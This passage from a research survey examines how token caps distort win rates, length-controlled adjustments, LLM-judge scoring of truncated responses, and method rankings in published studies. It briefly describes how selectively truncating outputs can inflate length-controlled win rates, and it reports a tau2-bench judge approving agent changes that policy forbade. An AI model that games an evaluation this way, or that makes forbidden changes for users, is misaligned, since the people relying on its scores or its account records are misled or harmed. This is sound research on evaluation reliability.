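Under a cap, the length of a response is its natural length or the cap, whichever is smaller. A cap can therefore shrink the length difference between two responses or leave it unchanged, but never widen it. Suppose method A's response would be 400 tokens long without a cap and method B's 200. At a cap of 512, A's response is 200 tokens longer. At 256, it is 56 tokens longer, and at 128 the two are equally long.

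Singhal and colleagues may have encountered this effect. They capped responses at 256 tokens during evaluation, and after PPO the responses on Stack averaged 257, so nearly all of them must have reached the limit. The paper prints three of the trained model's responses to Stack questions, and two of them stop mid-sentence. The researchers suggest that responses on Stack were already near the limit before training and had little room to grow, which would help explain why length accounted for less of the reward gain there, and that technical questions may depend more on other qualities. If the limit was the main reason, it made the trained model look less dependent on length than it was.

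A falling win rate is harder to interpret, because a 128-token cap shrinks A's lead whether A's advantage was unfair or deserved. A's extra 200 tokens might repeat what it has already written, or they might contain the worked example that the user asked for.

The Tulu 2 results suggest that real methods often combine the two. About a third of the 7B model's gain from DPO disappeared when Hu and colleagues matched lengths. A short cap might remove that third, but it would also cut some of the text responsible for the rest. At the ratio of words to tokens in Liu's factual responses, 128 tokens is about 86 words, less than a third of the average response after DPO.

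### What a cap does to the statistical adjustment

The length-controlled win rate depends on accurate lengths. The recorded length of a truncated response is what statisticians call censored, because it equals the cap whether the model would have written ten more tokens or a thousand.

If a judge compares two methods directly under a common cap, Δ is zero for every pair in which both responses reach it. The length term is then also zero, so the correction removes nothing. A researcher could find that the length-controlled win rate is almost identical to the raw one and wrongly conclude that neither method benefits from length. Counting characters instead of tokens gives truncated responses slightly different lengths, but the differences reflect word length, not how much more each model would have written. If both responses reach the cap in nearly all pairs, s is also tiny, and dividing by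 it magnifies these differences.

The problem is different on AlpacaEval, where the baseline responses are complete and average 363 words. Suppose the baseline lengths have a standard deviation of 150 words and a 128-token cap cuts every tested response to about 86 words. For baseline lengths within one standard deviation of the average, tanh(Δ ÷ s) lies between about −0.7 and −1. Almost no pairs have equal lengths, so the regression's estimate at Δ = 0 is an extrapolation. The length term also varies so little that it is hard to distinguish from θ, the model's general advantage. We therefore can't tell from these data whether the model loses because it is worse or because its responses are short.

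A cap that cuts off only some responses can make the estimate too high. The responses that finish tend to be for prompts that need only short answers, where the baseline is also brief and the tested model may do well. The truncated responses are compared with much longer baseline responses and mostly lose. The regression can attribute those losses to length and predict a good result at equal length, even if the model could not have written a good long response.

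Dubois and colleagues tested an extreme version of this pattern. They cut GPT-4's responses to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled estimate was 25.9%. To limit this manipulation, they added a penalty that keeps φ small, so that the regression attributes poor results to θ first. The estimate fell to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure. An ordinary cap applies regardless of quality, so its effect is probably smaller, but the test confirms that truncation can distort the length-controlled estimate.

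Matching or sorting responses by length also causes problems. In AdapAlpaca, a response cut off at 86 words goes into the 0–200 word range, where it is compared with a complete response that GPT-4 wrote to fit that range. With the method that Fränken and colleagues used, two responses that both reach the cap count as "shorter or equal". If most pairs do so, the "longer" group is small but still determines half of the final average. Dubois and colleagues found this kind of sorting especially easy to manipulate, with their truncated responses gaining 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 under the penalized regression.

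A high cap avoids most of these problems. *RainbowPO* (2024), a comparison of preference optimization methods, allowed 4,096 new tokens per response when it measured length-controlled win rates. Few ordinary chat responses are that long, so nearly all the recorded lengths should reflect complete responses.

### Whether a common cap is a fair length control

When both responses reach a short cap, neither has a length advantage, so a judge that rewards padding has no extra text to reward. A researcher might therefore defend the cap, with some justification, as a way to control for length. It gives both methods the same number of tokens, keeps either from winning by rambling, and doesn't rely on a regression to correct for length.

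Equal caps don't guarantee equal lengths or equally complete responses. If one method produces short responses and the other long ones, the cap may truncate only the long ones, leaving the judge to compare complete responses with incomplete ones. All five of Soumik's judges usually preferred a complete response to a truncated copy of it, so the cap replaces the advantage of the method with longer responses with a penalty for truncation.

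When the cap cuts off both responses, the judge compares only their openings. A method whose responses state the conclusion first will do better than one whose responses explain the background first, although a user who read both to the end might prefer the second. The opening of a longer response also doesn't show how well the model could answer if it were meant to use only 128 tokens. In the mathematics experiments by Zeng and colleagues, training for brevity preserved far more accuracy than a hard cap did.

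The right length also depends on the request. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025), a study of reward models, argues that earlier length corrections lost accuracy by ignoring this. A single cap has the same weakness. It hardly affects the answer to a question about a date but removes most of an essay, so the comparison mainly tests performance on prompts with short answers.

A common cap is fair when the intended product cuts responses off at the same length, because users would see the same truncated responses as the judge. It is also harmless when it is high enough that almost every response finishes. To compare methods at a short length, it is fairer to state the limit in the prompt, as *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* recommends for evaluation, and keep the cap above that limit.

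## How judges score responses that stop partway

When a length cap cuts off one or both responses in a pair, the win rate depends partly on how heavily the judge marks down unfinished text. There is little direct evidence on this. The two closest tests cover 25 pairs of responses and 35 truncated responses.

### Complete responses against shortened copies

Soumik's study of padding also tested truncation by cutting copies of 25 thorough responses, which averaged 485 words, to about 40% of their length, always at the end of a sentence. Five judges then chose between each full response and its shortened copy. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the full response in all 25 pairs, GPT-4o in 24 and Llama 3.3-70B in 22. Soumik also tried two more elaborate judge prompts. One asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the other added a scoring rubric and had judges compare each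 pair in both orders. The judges still chose the full response in 88% to 100% of pairs, although individual judges' totals changed by up to three pairs.

A judge that prefers long responses would make the same choices as one that notices missing content. Either explanation could fit Llama and the two Gemini models, because they also favored padded responses. Claude and GPT-4o did not favor padding, so they were probably reacting to the missing content.

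The test differs from a real comparison in two ways. The shortened copies ended on a full stop and could pass for brief answers, whereas a token cap usually stops a response mid-sentence, which judges might penalize more heavily. Each shortened copy also came from the response it was competing against, so the full version was better by construction. Researchers comparing alignment methods need to know whether a judge would choose a complete but mediocre response over the opening of a better one. They can't learn this from Soumik's pairs, which establish that judges penalize truncation but not how large the penalty is.

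### Responses that ran on until the cap

In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), DeShong, Kannan and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to give feedback to dental hygiene students. They trained each model on 1,000, 2,000 and 3,800 examples, then gave the six resulting models the same 200 scenarios. They capped responses at 1,536 tokens, three times the median length of the training responses. The cap cut off 24 responses from the Qwen model trained on 2,000 examples and 11 from the one trained on 3,800, but none from the Granite models.

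Five judges scored each response by itself on seven qualities. The table compares the average scores of the 35 truncated responses with those of the 365 other responses from the same two Qwen models. Scores run from 0 to 1, and each cell gives the average for the truncated responses first.

| Judge | Completeness | Relevance | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.829, 0.846 | 0.436, 0.981 | 0.271, 0.955 |
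| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.807, 0.781 | 0.479, 0.988 | 0.714, 0.991 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 0.892, 0.939 | 0.629, 0.998 | 0.629, 0.992 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.800, 0.854 | 0.607, 0.990 | 0.636, 0.816 |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 0.914, 0.947 | 0.979, 0.992 | 0.693, 0.864 |

All five judges gave the truncated responses lower scores for following instructions, and four gave them much lower scores for relevance. Completeness scores changed little, and GPT-6.1 Sol rated the truncated responses 0.026 higher than the others. That difference, on 35 responses, could be due to chance. The higher rating may also be correct, although DeShong and colleagues count it against the judge. Nearly all the truncated Qwen responses had already given their feedback and then continued with repeated, unrelated or invented text until they reached the cap. If the feedback was complete, the cap removed only more of the unwanted text.

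The low scores are therefore probably due more to the run-on text than to the truncation. All 35 responses also came from Qwen models, so other features of those models' writing may have affected the scores. The comparison is better evidence about models that fail to stop than about responses that need a higher length limit. The judges disagreed even about the run-on responses, since Granite-4.2-30B gave them nearly full marks for relevance.

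The truncated responses affected the comparison between the two models. Among the models trained on 3,800 examples, Granite scored better in 29 of the 35 combinations of judge and quality, and in 26 once the researchers excluded the 11 truncated responses. The effect was clearer among the models trained on 2,000 examples, where Granite met the researchers' standard for a reliable lead on both relevance and instruction following with the truncated responses included, but on neither without them. Excluding them is not obviously fairer, because failing to end a response is a fault in a model.

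Truncated responses can also drop out of an average unnoticed if software skips missing scores. Gemma-4-31B-it returned no usable completeness score for 5 of the 35 truncated responses (14%), compared with about 4% of all responses in the study. The numbers are small, but such software may skip truncated responses more often than others.

### Telling the judge to overlook the cut

Some researchers who use short caps mention truncation in the judge's prompt. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, tested a method that builds a response from short segments and tends to reject those that a reward model scores poorly. They capped responses at 128 tokens and used GPT-4 and Claude 3 as judges. Their prompts for grading one response and for comparing two both included the same instruction that if a response appears cut off because of length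 constraints, "it should not negatively impact the score".

The origin of the sentence about cut-off responses is uncertain. Li and colleagues took their comparison prompt from *ARGS* (2024), which describes an earlier way of guiding generation with a reward model. The *ARGS* prompt has almost the same wording but lacks that sentence. Li and colleagues developed their grading prompt from one that Zhao, Yang and colleagues used in 2024 in their work on jailbreaking, or getting around a model's safety training. The sentence may come from that prompt, or Li and colleagues may have written it and added it to both of theirs.

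*Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (2026) uses a milder judge prompt. The prompt includes instructions for GPT-4o to consider that a response might be truncated and not to prefer longer responses. It leaves any allowance for truncation to the judge.

Instructions like these can stop a judge from penalizing the break itself, such as a half-finished last sentence, which is reasonable because the experimenter caused the break. But they can't restore the missing text. Suppose two models answer a question about a medicine, and both responses stop just before giving the dose. One model would have given the right dose and the other a dangerous one, but the judge can't tell which. If the judge assumes that both responses would have continued well, it gives the second model credit for a correct dose that the model would not have given.

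All three prompts, including the one from *ARGS*, also offset their leniency by asking the judge to consider depth and level of detail. A response cut at 128 tokens has less of both, even if the judge ignores how it ends.

Judges also make this allowance unevenly. A response that reaches the cap at the end of a sentence looks complete, so the judge may make no allowance for it, even though it may have lost as much as a response cut off mid-sentence. A judge could also mistake run-on text like Qwen's dental feedback for a response that needed more room, and excuse it.

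### What early stopping removes

Overlooking the cut would matter less if the missing text mostly repeated what came before. Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Truncation*, examined this while trying to make models less wordy. They wrote software that raises the score of the end-of-sequence token as a response grows, but only where the model is uncertain about its next token. The response ends when:

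uncertainty × weight × length > 1

Here uncertainty and length both range from 0 to 1. Uncertainty rises with the spread of the model's next-token probabilities, and length rises with the number of tokens written so far. The weight is fixed at 1.1.

On 64 test questions from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, the software cut the output of three small open models by 20% to 34%. The researchers compared the shortened responses with the originals using BERTScore, which measures how closely the words of two texts match in meaning. They had set the maximum acceptable drop in score beforehand at 0.15 to 0.20, depending on the model, and all three models stayed within their limits.

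By this measure, the software had shortened the responses with little loss, but the formula does not account for a response's content. The software changes only the score of the stop tokens, so under greedy decoding its output is always the opening of the original response. With the chosen settings, it ended a response at the first uncertain point after roughly 380 to 400 tokens, so it was in effect a generation cap with a slightly variable position.

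The researchers checked 17 of Mistral-7B's responses closely. The software had shortened eight of them, and seven of those ended mid-sentence. It had removed 56 sentences, all of which contained new content, and kept all 12 redundant sentences in the same responses.

The responses passed the similarity test partly because the software left about half of them unchanged. Those it shortened lost an average of 0.10 to 0.18 on the part of BERTScore that reflects how much of the original remains, but the unchanged ones lowered the average loss across all responses. Any cap that affects only the longer responses can lower the overall average in the same way.

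A stricter measure detected the loss. On 24 other prompts, a separate model estimated how well each sentence of the original was supported by some sentence in the shortened version.

| Model | Tokens removed | Coverage of the full response | Coverage after early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.0% | 0.958 | 0.785 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.3% | 0.988 | 0.886 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.3% | 0.989 | 0.753 |

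Coverage fell nearly in proportion to the text removed, so the ends of these responses held almost as much content per token as the rest.

Alyosify and colleagues propose a general test for methods that shorten text. They cut the original response at every length and plot how much content remains, a curve they call the truncation frontier. A method reduces wordiness only if its responses keep more content than the original cut to the same length. Otherwise, it has only stopped early. They tried 23 families of training-free techniques, and none was better than truncation at choosing what to keep unless the researchers supplied the right choices.

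The researchers then built a filter that hides a passage if a language model judges that it follows from the text already shown. The filter beat the frontier, but when the researchers read 936 of the hidden passages, they found that 59% of the omissions damaged the response. For example, the filter hid "It is a unisex name" after several names in a list because the same sentence had already appeared after another name. A small LLM judge, Phi-3.5-mini, rated about nine in ten of the harmful omissions as recoverable from the remaining text. With a revised filter that had narrower rules, about one in ten omissions was still harmful.

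These experiments measured similarity and coverage, not win rates, so they don't predict how a judge would compare two methods. They do weaken the argument that a short length limit mainly removes padding, because only 2% to 6% of the sentences in ordinary responses restated something earlier. However, that figure doesn't include padding that consists of new but useless detail.

### A worked example with a strict and a lenient judge

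In a hypothetical example, a cap cuts off 60% of method A's responses and, independently, 20% of method B's. A strict judge penalizes truncated responses heavily, while a lenient judge mostly overlooks the cut.

| Responses cut off | Share of prompts | A's win rate, strict judge | A's win rate, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.40 × 0.80 = 32% | 60% | 60% |
| Only A's | 0.60 × 0.80 = 48% | 30% | 55% |
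| Only B's | 0.40 × 0.20 = 8% | 85% | 65% |
| Both | 0.60 × 0.20 = 12% | 55% | 55% |
| All prompts | 100% | 47% | 57% |

Weighting each win rate by its share of prompts gives the strict judge's total:

0.32 × 60% + 0.48 × 30% + 0.08 × 85% + 0.12 × 55% = 47%

The strict judge prefers B overall, even though A wins more often when both responses are complete and when both are truncated. A loses because in nearly half of the comparisons its response is truncated and B's is complete. The lenient judge prefers A on the same responses.

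The reversal comes from the gap between the two truncation rates. If the cap also cut off 60% of B's responses, A would win 57% of the time even under the strict judge. The assumption of independence matters much less. A prompt that needs a long answer is likely to produce responses over the cap from both methods. But even if the cap cut off A's response on every prompt where it cut off B's, the totals would still round to 47% and 57%.

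A's win rate without a cap depends on how its complete responses would do on the prompts where the cap now cuts them off, so the lenient judge's 57% doesn't estimate it. Suppose A would win 60% of the time on the other prompts. If it would win 70% of the time on the prompts where it is cut off, its overall win rate without a cap would be 66%. If it would win only 45% of the time on those prompts, the overall rate would be 51%. Lenient instructions can't reveal which case is true, because the judge never sees the rest of the response.

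### When the judge's input is cut too

A response can end naturally and still reach the judge incomplete. Judges and reward models have their own input limits, and researchers sometimes shorten the input further to save money. The truncation rate would then be zero even though the judge read truncated text.

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested whether this mattered on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent serves simulated airline and retail customers and can change their records. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read a transcript of each conversation and decided whether the agent had handled it correctly. Im limited each tool result to 600 characters and kept only the beginning and end of transcripts longer than 12,000 characters.

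Of 120 conversations that people had also labeled, 57 exceeded the limit. Im had the judge reassess all 120 with the full text. The judge's agreement with the human labels changed by at most two percentage points, which could be due to chance.

The shortening may have done little damage because it kept the end of the conversation, where the outcome usually appears. The judge was also very lenient. In 11 conversations, the agent made a change that the company's policy forbade. The judge approved all 11 from the shortened transcripts and 10 from the full ones, so missing text was not the main reason for this judge's mistakes. A more discriminating judge might have made better use of the full transcripts, so the result doesn't establish that shortening is safe in general.

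Shortening did more damage in a study that kept only the beginning of each text. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) trained small classifiers to predict which of two replies people had preferred, using a language model's internal activity as it read them. The data came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's published collection of human preferences. The two texts in each pair are the same conversation except for the final reply.

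In an earlier version of the analysis, Kirin's software kept only the first 384 tokens of each conversation. This removed all the text that differed in 615 of the 8,000 test pairs, and another 34 pairs were identical from the start. The classifier gave both members of each of these 649 pairs the same score, and the evaluation code counted every tie as a mistake.

The reported accuracy was 56.5%, with each conversation cut to its first 384 tokens. Accuracy was 61.5% on the 7,351 pairs that still differed after the cut, and 60.6% overall when each tie counted as half correct. Keeping the last 384 tokens instead also gave 60.6%, and the only identical pairs were the 34 that had been identical before the cut.

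Kirin tested classifiers, not LLM judges, but a judge with the same input limit would have the same problem. If it receives two identical texts, it can only call a tie or choose for an irrelevant reason, such as which came first. As long as the researcher randomizes the order, both pull the win rate toward 50% and make the two methods look more alike than they are. Checking for identical inputs catches pairs whose differences were all cut off, but misses pairs in which the judge receives only the first few words of each reply. Long conversations are the most vulnerable, because the earlier turns can use up most of the judge's limit before the replies begin.

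## Published comparisons in which the cap matters to the ranking

A cap can distort a comparison without changing which method wins. In the most detailed published test, one training method beat another at both caps, but most of the winner's lead on hard problems disappeared at the shorter cap. In other studies, leads shrank, disappeared or reversed as the cap rose, though some of these changes are small enough to be due to chance. The studies below that varied the cap all used tasks with checkable answers.

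### GRPO and RFT on counting problems

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with RFT on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model without instruction training. Both methods used the same problems and checker, which gave a response 1 point for the right final number and 0 otherwise. RFT trained on correct responses that the original model had written before training. GRPO drew new responses from the model as it trained, at each of 300 steps, and learned from both correct and wrong ones.

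A typical hard problem is to take the integers from 3 to 51, keep the even ones, keep those divisible by 8, square them, reverse their digits and find the lower of the two middle values. The answer is 652. A model has to carry out each step correctly on every number, so problems with more steps and wider ranges need longer responses.

Chaudhry trained each method on three sets of problems: 100 easy ones, 100 of mixed difficulty, and 73 "curated" problems from the mixed set that the original model had solved in some but not all of its eight attempts. Each combination was run with three random seeds, making 18 trained models. The ordinary test set has 300 new problems of two to five steps. The harder one has 200 problems of six to eight steps with wider ranges of numbers.

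Every response had a cap of 4,352 tokens, and a response that reached it scored zero. For the type of problem that needed the most room, 99% of the original model's correct responses were shorter than about 3,500 tokens, and Chaudhry set the cap a quarter above that. The median correct response was only 261 to 617 tokens long, depending on the type of problem.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary set | Truncated, ordinary set | Accuracy, harder set | Truncated, harder set | Accuracy of finished responses, harder set |
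|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.3% | 4.3% | 25.0% | 13.0% | 29% |
| RFT, easy | 65.9% | 2.4% | 25.5% | 10.5% | 28% |
| RFT, mixed | 69.6% | 2.0% | 27.3% | 12.2% | 31% |
| RFT, curated | 66.9% | 3.1% | 28.5% | 14.8% | 33% |
| GRPO, easy | 74.3% | 3.0% | 33.8% | 26.2% | 46% |
| GRPO, mixed | 78.8% | 8.7% | 30.8% | 47.5% | 59% |
| GRPO, curated | 77.8% | 7.6% | 31.5% | 34.8% | 48% |

The figures for trained models are averages over three runs. The last column is accuracy on the harder set divided by the share of responses that finished.

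On the ordinary set, GRPO led RFT by 8.4 points after training on easy problems, 9.2 on mixed ones and 10.9 on curated ones. It would still have led if every truncated RFT response had been right and every truncated GRPO response wrong. On the harder set, its lead was 8.3 points after training on easy problems, but only 3.5 on mixed ones and 3.0 on curated ones. Chaudhry drew no conclusion from the harder set because the cap had cut off so many of GRPO's responses.

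#### Why the cap hurt GRPO more

The cap suited the original model, but training with GRPO made its responses longer. RFT, which trained the model on complete responses, slightly reduced truncation on the ordinary set. This reduction depended on training the end-of-sequence token. Chaudhry's first version of RFT did not do this, and truncation on the validation problems rose to 36%. Without the later correction, GRPO would probably have won by a larger margin, for a reason unrelated to counting.

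GRPO also improved most on the problems that need the longest responses. On the ordinary set, 85% of the improvement from GRPO on mixed problems came from the hardest third of the test, where the cap still cut off 13% of its responses. The cap may therefore hide part of what the model had learned.

The last column of the table exaggerates the difference between the methods, since finished responses tend to be those to easier problems. The bias is probably strongest for the GRPO model trained on mixed problems, which finished only about half of its responses.

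Truncation may also have affected the differences between runs of the same method. For each of the three GRPO training sets, the run with the lowest truncation rate on the harder set also had the highest accuracy there. The three runs on curated problems had truncation rates of 19.5%, 40.0% and 45.0%, and accuracies of 36.0%, 29.5% and 29.0% respectively.

#### The rerun at 8,704 tokens

Chaudhry then doubled the cap for some of the models without retraining them. The rerun included the GRPO and RFT models trained on curated problems, along with a version of RFT that repeated the process three times, each time drawing responses from the latest model.

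| GRPO's lead (curated problems) | Cap of 4,352 | Cap of 8,704 |
|---|---|---|
| Over RFT, ordinary set | 10.9 points | 15.0 points |
| Over RFT, harder set | 3.0 points | 11.5 points |
| Over repeated RFT, ordinary set | 7.7 points | 11.9 points |
| Over repeated RFT, harder set | 2.7 points | 10.7 points |

The order of the methods stayed the same, but the conclusion about harder problems changed. At the lower cap, the 95% interval for GRPO's lead over RFT on the harder set ran from −2.5 to 8.5 points, so the methods might have been equally good. At the higher cap, it ran from 6.0 to 17.0. Evaluating the same model on a different machine could change its accuracy on the harder set by up to 5 points, which is more than GRPO's lead at the lower cap but less than half its lead at the higher cap.

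Even the 8,704-token limit cut off 11% to 31% of the GRPO models' responses on the harder set, so the lead might grow further with a higher limit. Chaudhry decided on the rerun after seeing the first results and treats it as exploratory.

The rerun left out a comparison in which the cap may have reversed the order. GRPO did better on the ordinary set after training on mixed problems than on easy ones (78.8% vs. 74.3%), but worse on the harder set (30.8% vs. 33.8%). On the harder set, the model trained on mixed problems had far more of its responses cut off. If about one in seven of each model's truncated responses would have been correct if allowed to finish, the two models would tie, and any higher share would put the model trained on mixed problems ahead. The 3-point gap is also small enough to be chance, so it is not good evidence that easy problems prepare a model better for hard ones.

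### Searching during generation instead of training

Decoding-time methods leave the model's weights alone and spend more computation on each response. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ETS*, asked whether this could replace reinforcement learning. Their method, energy-guided test-time scaling (ETS), starts from a known mathematical result. If training rewards good responses but penalizes moving away from the starting model, the ideal trained model satisfies:

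probability of a response ∝ probability under the starting model × exp(reward ÷ λ)

The setting λ controls how strongly the reward counts. Reinforcement learning approaches this ideal distribution by changing the model's weights, while ETS tries to draw responses from it directly. The model writes several candidates for the next passage, then several complete continuations of each. ETS averages exp(reward ÷ λ) over each candidate's continuations and picks one candidate at random, with probability proportional to its average. It then repeats this for the following passage.

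The method has no answer key, so it gives a continuation a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. With λ set to 0.1, a matching continuation counts about 22,000 times as much as one that doesn't match. A faster version, ETS-IS, has a smaller model write the continuations and corrects for the difference between the two models.

The main experiments with ordinary token-by-token models used a cap of 512 tokens. The researchers also tried caps of 256 and 1,024 on Qwen3-8B, without a reasoning trace. They compared ETS with best-of-n, which here also used agreement among answers as its reward, and with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial responses during generation. The GRPO model was trained on problems from MATH, the source of MATH-500. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems.

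| Method | MATH-500: 256 | 512 | 1,024 | HumanEval: 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.2% | 60.0% | 67.2% | 61.0% | 58.5% | 61.6% |
| Beam search | 44.6% | 61.2% | 69.8% | 67.7% | 69.5% | 68.3% |
| Best-of-n | 49.8% | 65.2% | 76.2% | 67.1% | 67.1% | 62.2% |
| ETS | 55.6% | 72.4% | 76.8% | 68.9% | 71.3% | 67.1% |
| ETS-IS | 49.4% | 66.2% | 75.0% | 62.8% | 68.9% | 60.4% |
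| GRPO | 56.0% | 69.2% | 77.0% | 62.8% | 65.9% | 65.9% |

On MATH-500, GRPO is 0.4 points ahead of ETS with a cap of 256 tokens, 3.2 points behind at 512 and 0.2 points ahead at 1,024. Someone who saw only the result at 512 tokens would conclude that ETS does better than training, but from either of the other results they would conclude that the two are about equal.

#### Which changes could be chance

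The standard error of an accuracy score is approximately:

√(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ number of problems)

At accuracies near 70%, the standard error is about 2 points on the 500 problems of MATH-500 and 3.6 points on the 164 problems of HumanEval. The standard error of the difference between two methods is larger, about 3 and 5 points respectively if their mistakes are unrelated. It is probably somewhat smaller than that in practice, because both methods answer the same problems and tend to fail on the same ones.

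By this measure, the changes in ranking between GRPO and ETS on MATH-500 could all be due to chance. Their gaps at the three caps are 2, 16 and 1 problems out of 500. Even the 16-problem gap is only slightly larger than one standard error under the cautious assumption.

There is stronger evidence that the lead over best-of-n shrinks at the longest cap. On MATH-500, ETS leads best-of-n by 5.8 points at 256 tokens and 7.2 at 512, but by only 0.6 at 1,024. GRPO's lead over best-of-n falls from 6.2 points to 4.0 and then 0.8 at the same caps. The 7.2-point lead is about two and a half standard errors, so it probably reflects a real difference at 512 tokens. At 1,024 tokens, best-of-n, ETS, ETS-IS and GRPO are all within 2 points of each other. Best-of-n would then be more attractive than ETS, since at 512 tokens on this benchmark it took about 6 times as long as the original model, while ETS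 took about 10 times as long.

ETS may do better at short caps because it discards long-winded openings early. A continuation that reaches the cap before giving an answer is unlikely to match the majority, so ETS favors passages that lead to an answer within the cap. This is a guess, because accuracy doesn't show which responses finished.

On HumanEval, ETS scores best at caps of 256 and 512 tokens, and beam search scores best at 1,024. GRPO is 4.3 points behind best-of-n at 256 tokens and 3.7 ahead at 1,024. Both changes in ranking could be due to chance. The original model's score falls by 2.4 points between 256 and 512 tokens and then recovers. A higher cap should rarely make a single response worse, so the scores clearly vary at random by a few points. ETS's 12.8-point lead over the original model at 512 tokens is too large to be explained by this variation.

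The cap also changes how ETS works. The researchers divide the maximum length into a fixed number of passages, usually eight, so at 512 tokens the method chooses a new passage every 64 tokens. If they kept eight passages at 1,024 tokens, it would choose one every 128 tokens. A higher score at the longer cap could then come from the extra length, the coarser search or both.

Li, Zhang and colleagues capped responses at 512 tokens for their main results because most benchmarks gained little from a higher cap, though they note that MATH-500 was an exception. They say they lowered the cap for another baseline, Power Sampling, from the 3,072 tokens in its original settings to 512 because it took about 40 times as long as ordinary generation. It then scored 70.8% on MATH-500, slightly below ETS at 72.4%. All the methods had the same cap, but the original model still gained 7 points between 512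 and 1,024 tokens. The small lead of ETS is therefore weak evidence about how the two methods would compare with a high enough cap.

### A training gain that grows with the cap

Chance is less of a problem in a larger experiment on whether playing games improves a model's reasoning. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-4B on 100 games that present their boards as text. It then tested the model on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically checked problems in algebra, geometry, logic and other areas. Each model made 9,300 attempts at each cap.

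| Cap (tokens) | Original model | Trained on games | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2K | 21.22% | 23.40% | 2.18 |
| 8K | 44.11% | 53.33% | 9.23 |
| 16K | 54.23% | 62.58% | 8.35 |
| 32K | 56.04% | 63.48% | 7.44 |

The trained model was ahead overall at every cap, but its gain at 2K was less than a quarter of its gain at 8K. A researcher who tested only at 2K would correctly conclude that the games helped, but would greatly underestimate how much. At 2K, the trained model was also behind the original in two of the six categories, geometry and the grid puzzles known as ARC, though the deficits were under 1 point each and could be chance. At 8K it was ahead in both, by 15.6 points on the grid puzzles.

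The gain is largest at 8K and then declines. This would be expected if training had taught the model to reach some answers in fewer tokens, because the original model would catch up a little when both were allowed more tokens. The accuracy scores are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it, since a model can also improve without writing shorter responses. In the same study, versions trained on mathematics or code did write shorter responses to new problems of the kind they had trained on. Chaudhry found the opposite with GRPO on counting problems, so researchers can't assume that reinforcement learning makes responses longer or that a short cap always puts it at a disadvantage.

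Creus Castanyer and colleagues also compared the three kinds of training at 32K. The model trained on games scored 63.48%, the one trained on mathematics 62.29% and the one trained on code 58.98%. Games led mathematics by 1.19 points, with a 95% interval of 0.38 to 2.02. That interval covers the choice of test problems but not variation between training runs, and each model came from a single run. The original model gained 1.81 points when the cap was raised from 16K to 32K, so a difference in how much the games and mathematics models need the extra length could exceed the lead between them.

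### Rankings of models

The experiments above start from one model and vary how it is trained or how it generates text. Many published rankings compare finished models, which may also differ in size, training data and usual response length. A cap can change these rankings too, but the change is weak evidence of which alignment method is better.

Microsoft's Phi-4 and Phi-4-reasoning fall between the two cases, because Phi-4-reasoning is Phi-4 trained further on long worked solutions. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) gave 53 models elementary tasks such as adding a list of numbers or finding its median. With the full token budget, Phi-4 was right 78.92% of the time and averaged 379 tokens, while Phi-4-reasoning was right 72.23% of the time and averaged 6,066.

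At a cap of 1,024 tokens, Phi-4-reasoning's accuracy fell to 53.48%. Its responses averaged 1,013.5 tokens, so nearly all of them must have reached or come close to the cap. Phi-4's accuracy probably fell little, since its usual responses are much shorter and the researchers found that models without a reasoning trace were fairly stable under the limit. If its accuracy stayed near 79%, the gap between the two models widened from about 7 points to about 25.

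Phi-4-reasoning was also behind with the full budget, so the cap did not cause it to lose. But a study run only at 1,024 tokens would have suggested that the further training severely harmed performance on elementary arithmetic, when the harm was moderate.

The same results suggest a reversal elsewhere in the Phi family. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a variant with additional reinforcement learning, scored 69.54% with the full budget but 44.33% with a 1,024-token cap. The much smaller Phi-4-mini scored 54.55% with the full budget. It averages only 292 tokens per response, so the cap would probably change its score little, leaving it about 10 points ahead. That lead would matter for a product with the same limit, but it would be a misleading measure of arithmetic skill.

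#### Crossing curves at a programming olympiad

Even a cap of tens of thousands of tokens can affect how models rank. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) tested four models on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for secondary school students. They generated up to 5,000 programs for each part of each problem and varied the maximum response length. For this comparison, the score was the best that any program achieved, with no limit on submissions.

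DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3-235B-A22B did better at shorter limits, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b overtook them as the limit rose. Qwen's score stopped improving at about 48,000 tokens. The other three kept improving up to the longest limits tested, which were 64,000 tokens for DeepSeek and 120,000 for the two OpenAI models. The researchers attribute the OpenAI models' stronger results to their longer reasoning traces on difficult problems.

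The researchers report that 5,000 programs for each of the contest's 39 parts took about 7.3 billion tokens, which works out to roughly 37,000 tokens per program, including the reasoning. A cap of 32,768 tokens, which is generous for most mathematics benchmarks, would be below that average.

The scoring rule makes the crossing more striking. A model needs only one good program out of 5,000 to get full credit, so it can still get full credit when most of its responses are cut off. A test that allowed one response per problem would probably be even more sensitive to the limit. The comparison covers only these four models, and it doesn't show which differences in their training caused the crossing.

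### Win rates at a single short cap

None of the five studies above measured a win rate. They show that a cap can change the size of a lead on checked tasks, but not whether an LLM judge would rank two alignment methods differently on conversational prompts if the cap rose from 128 tokens to 1,024.

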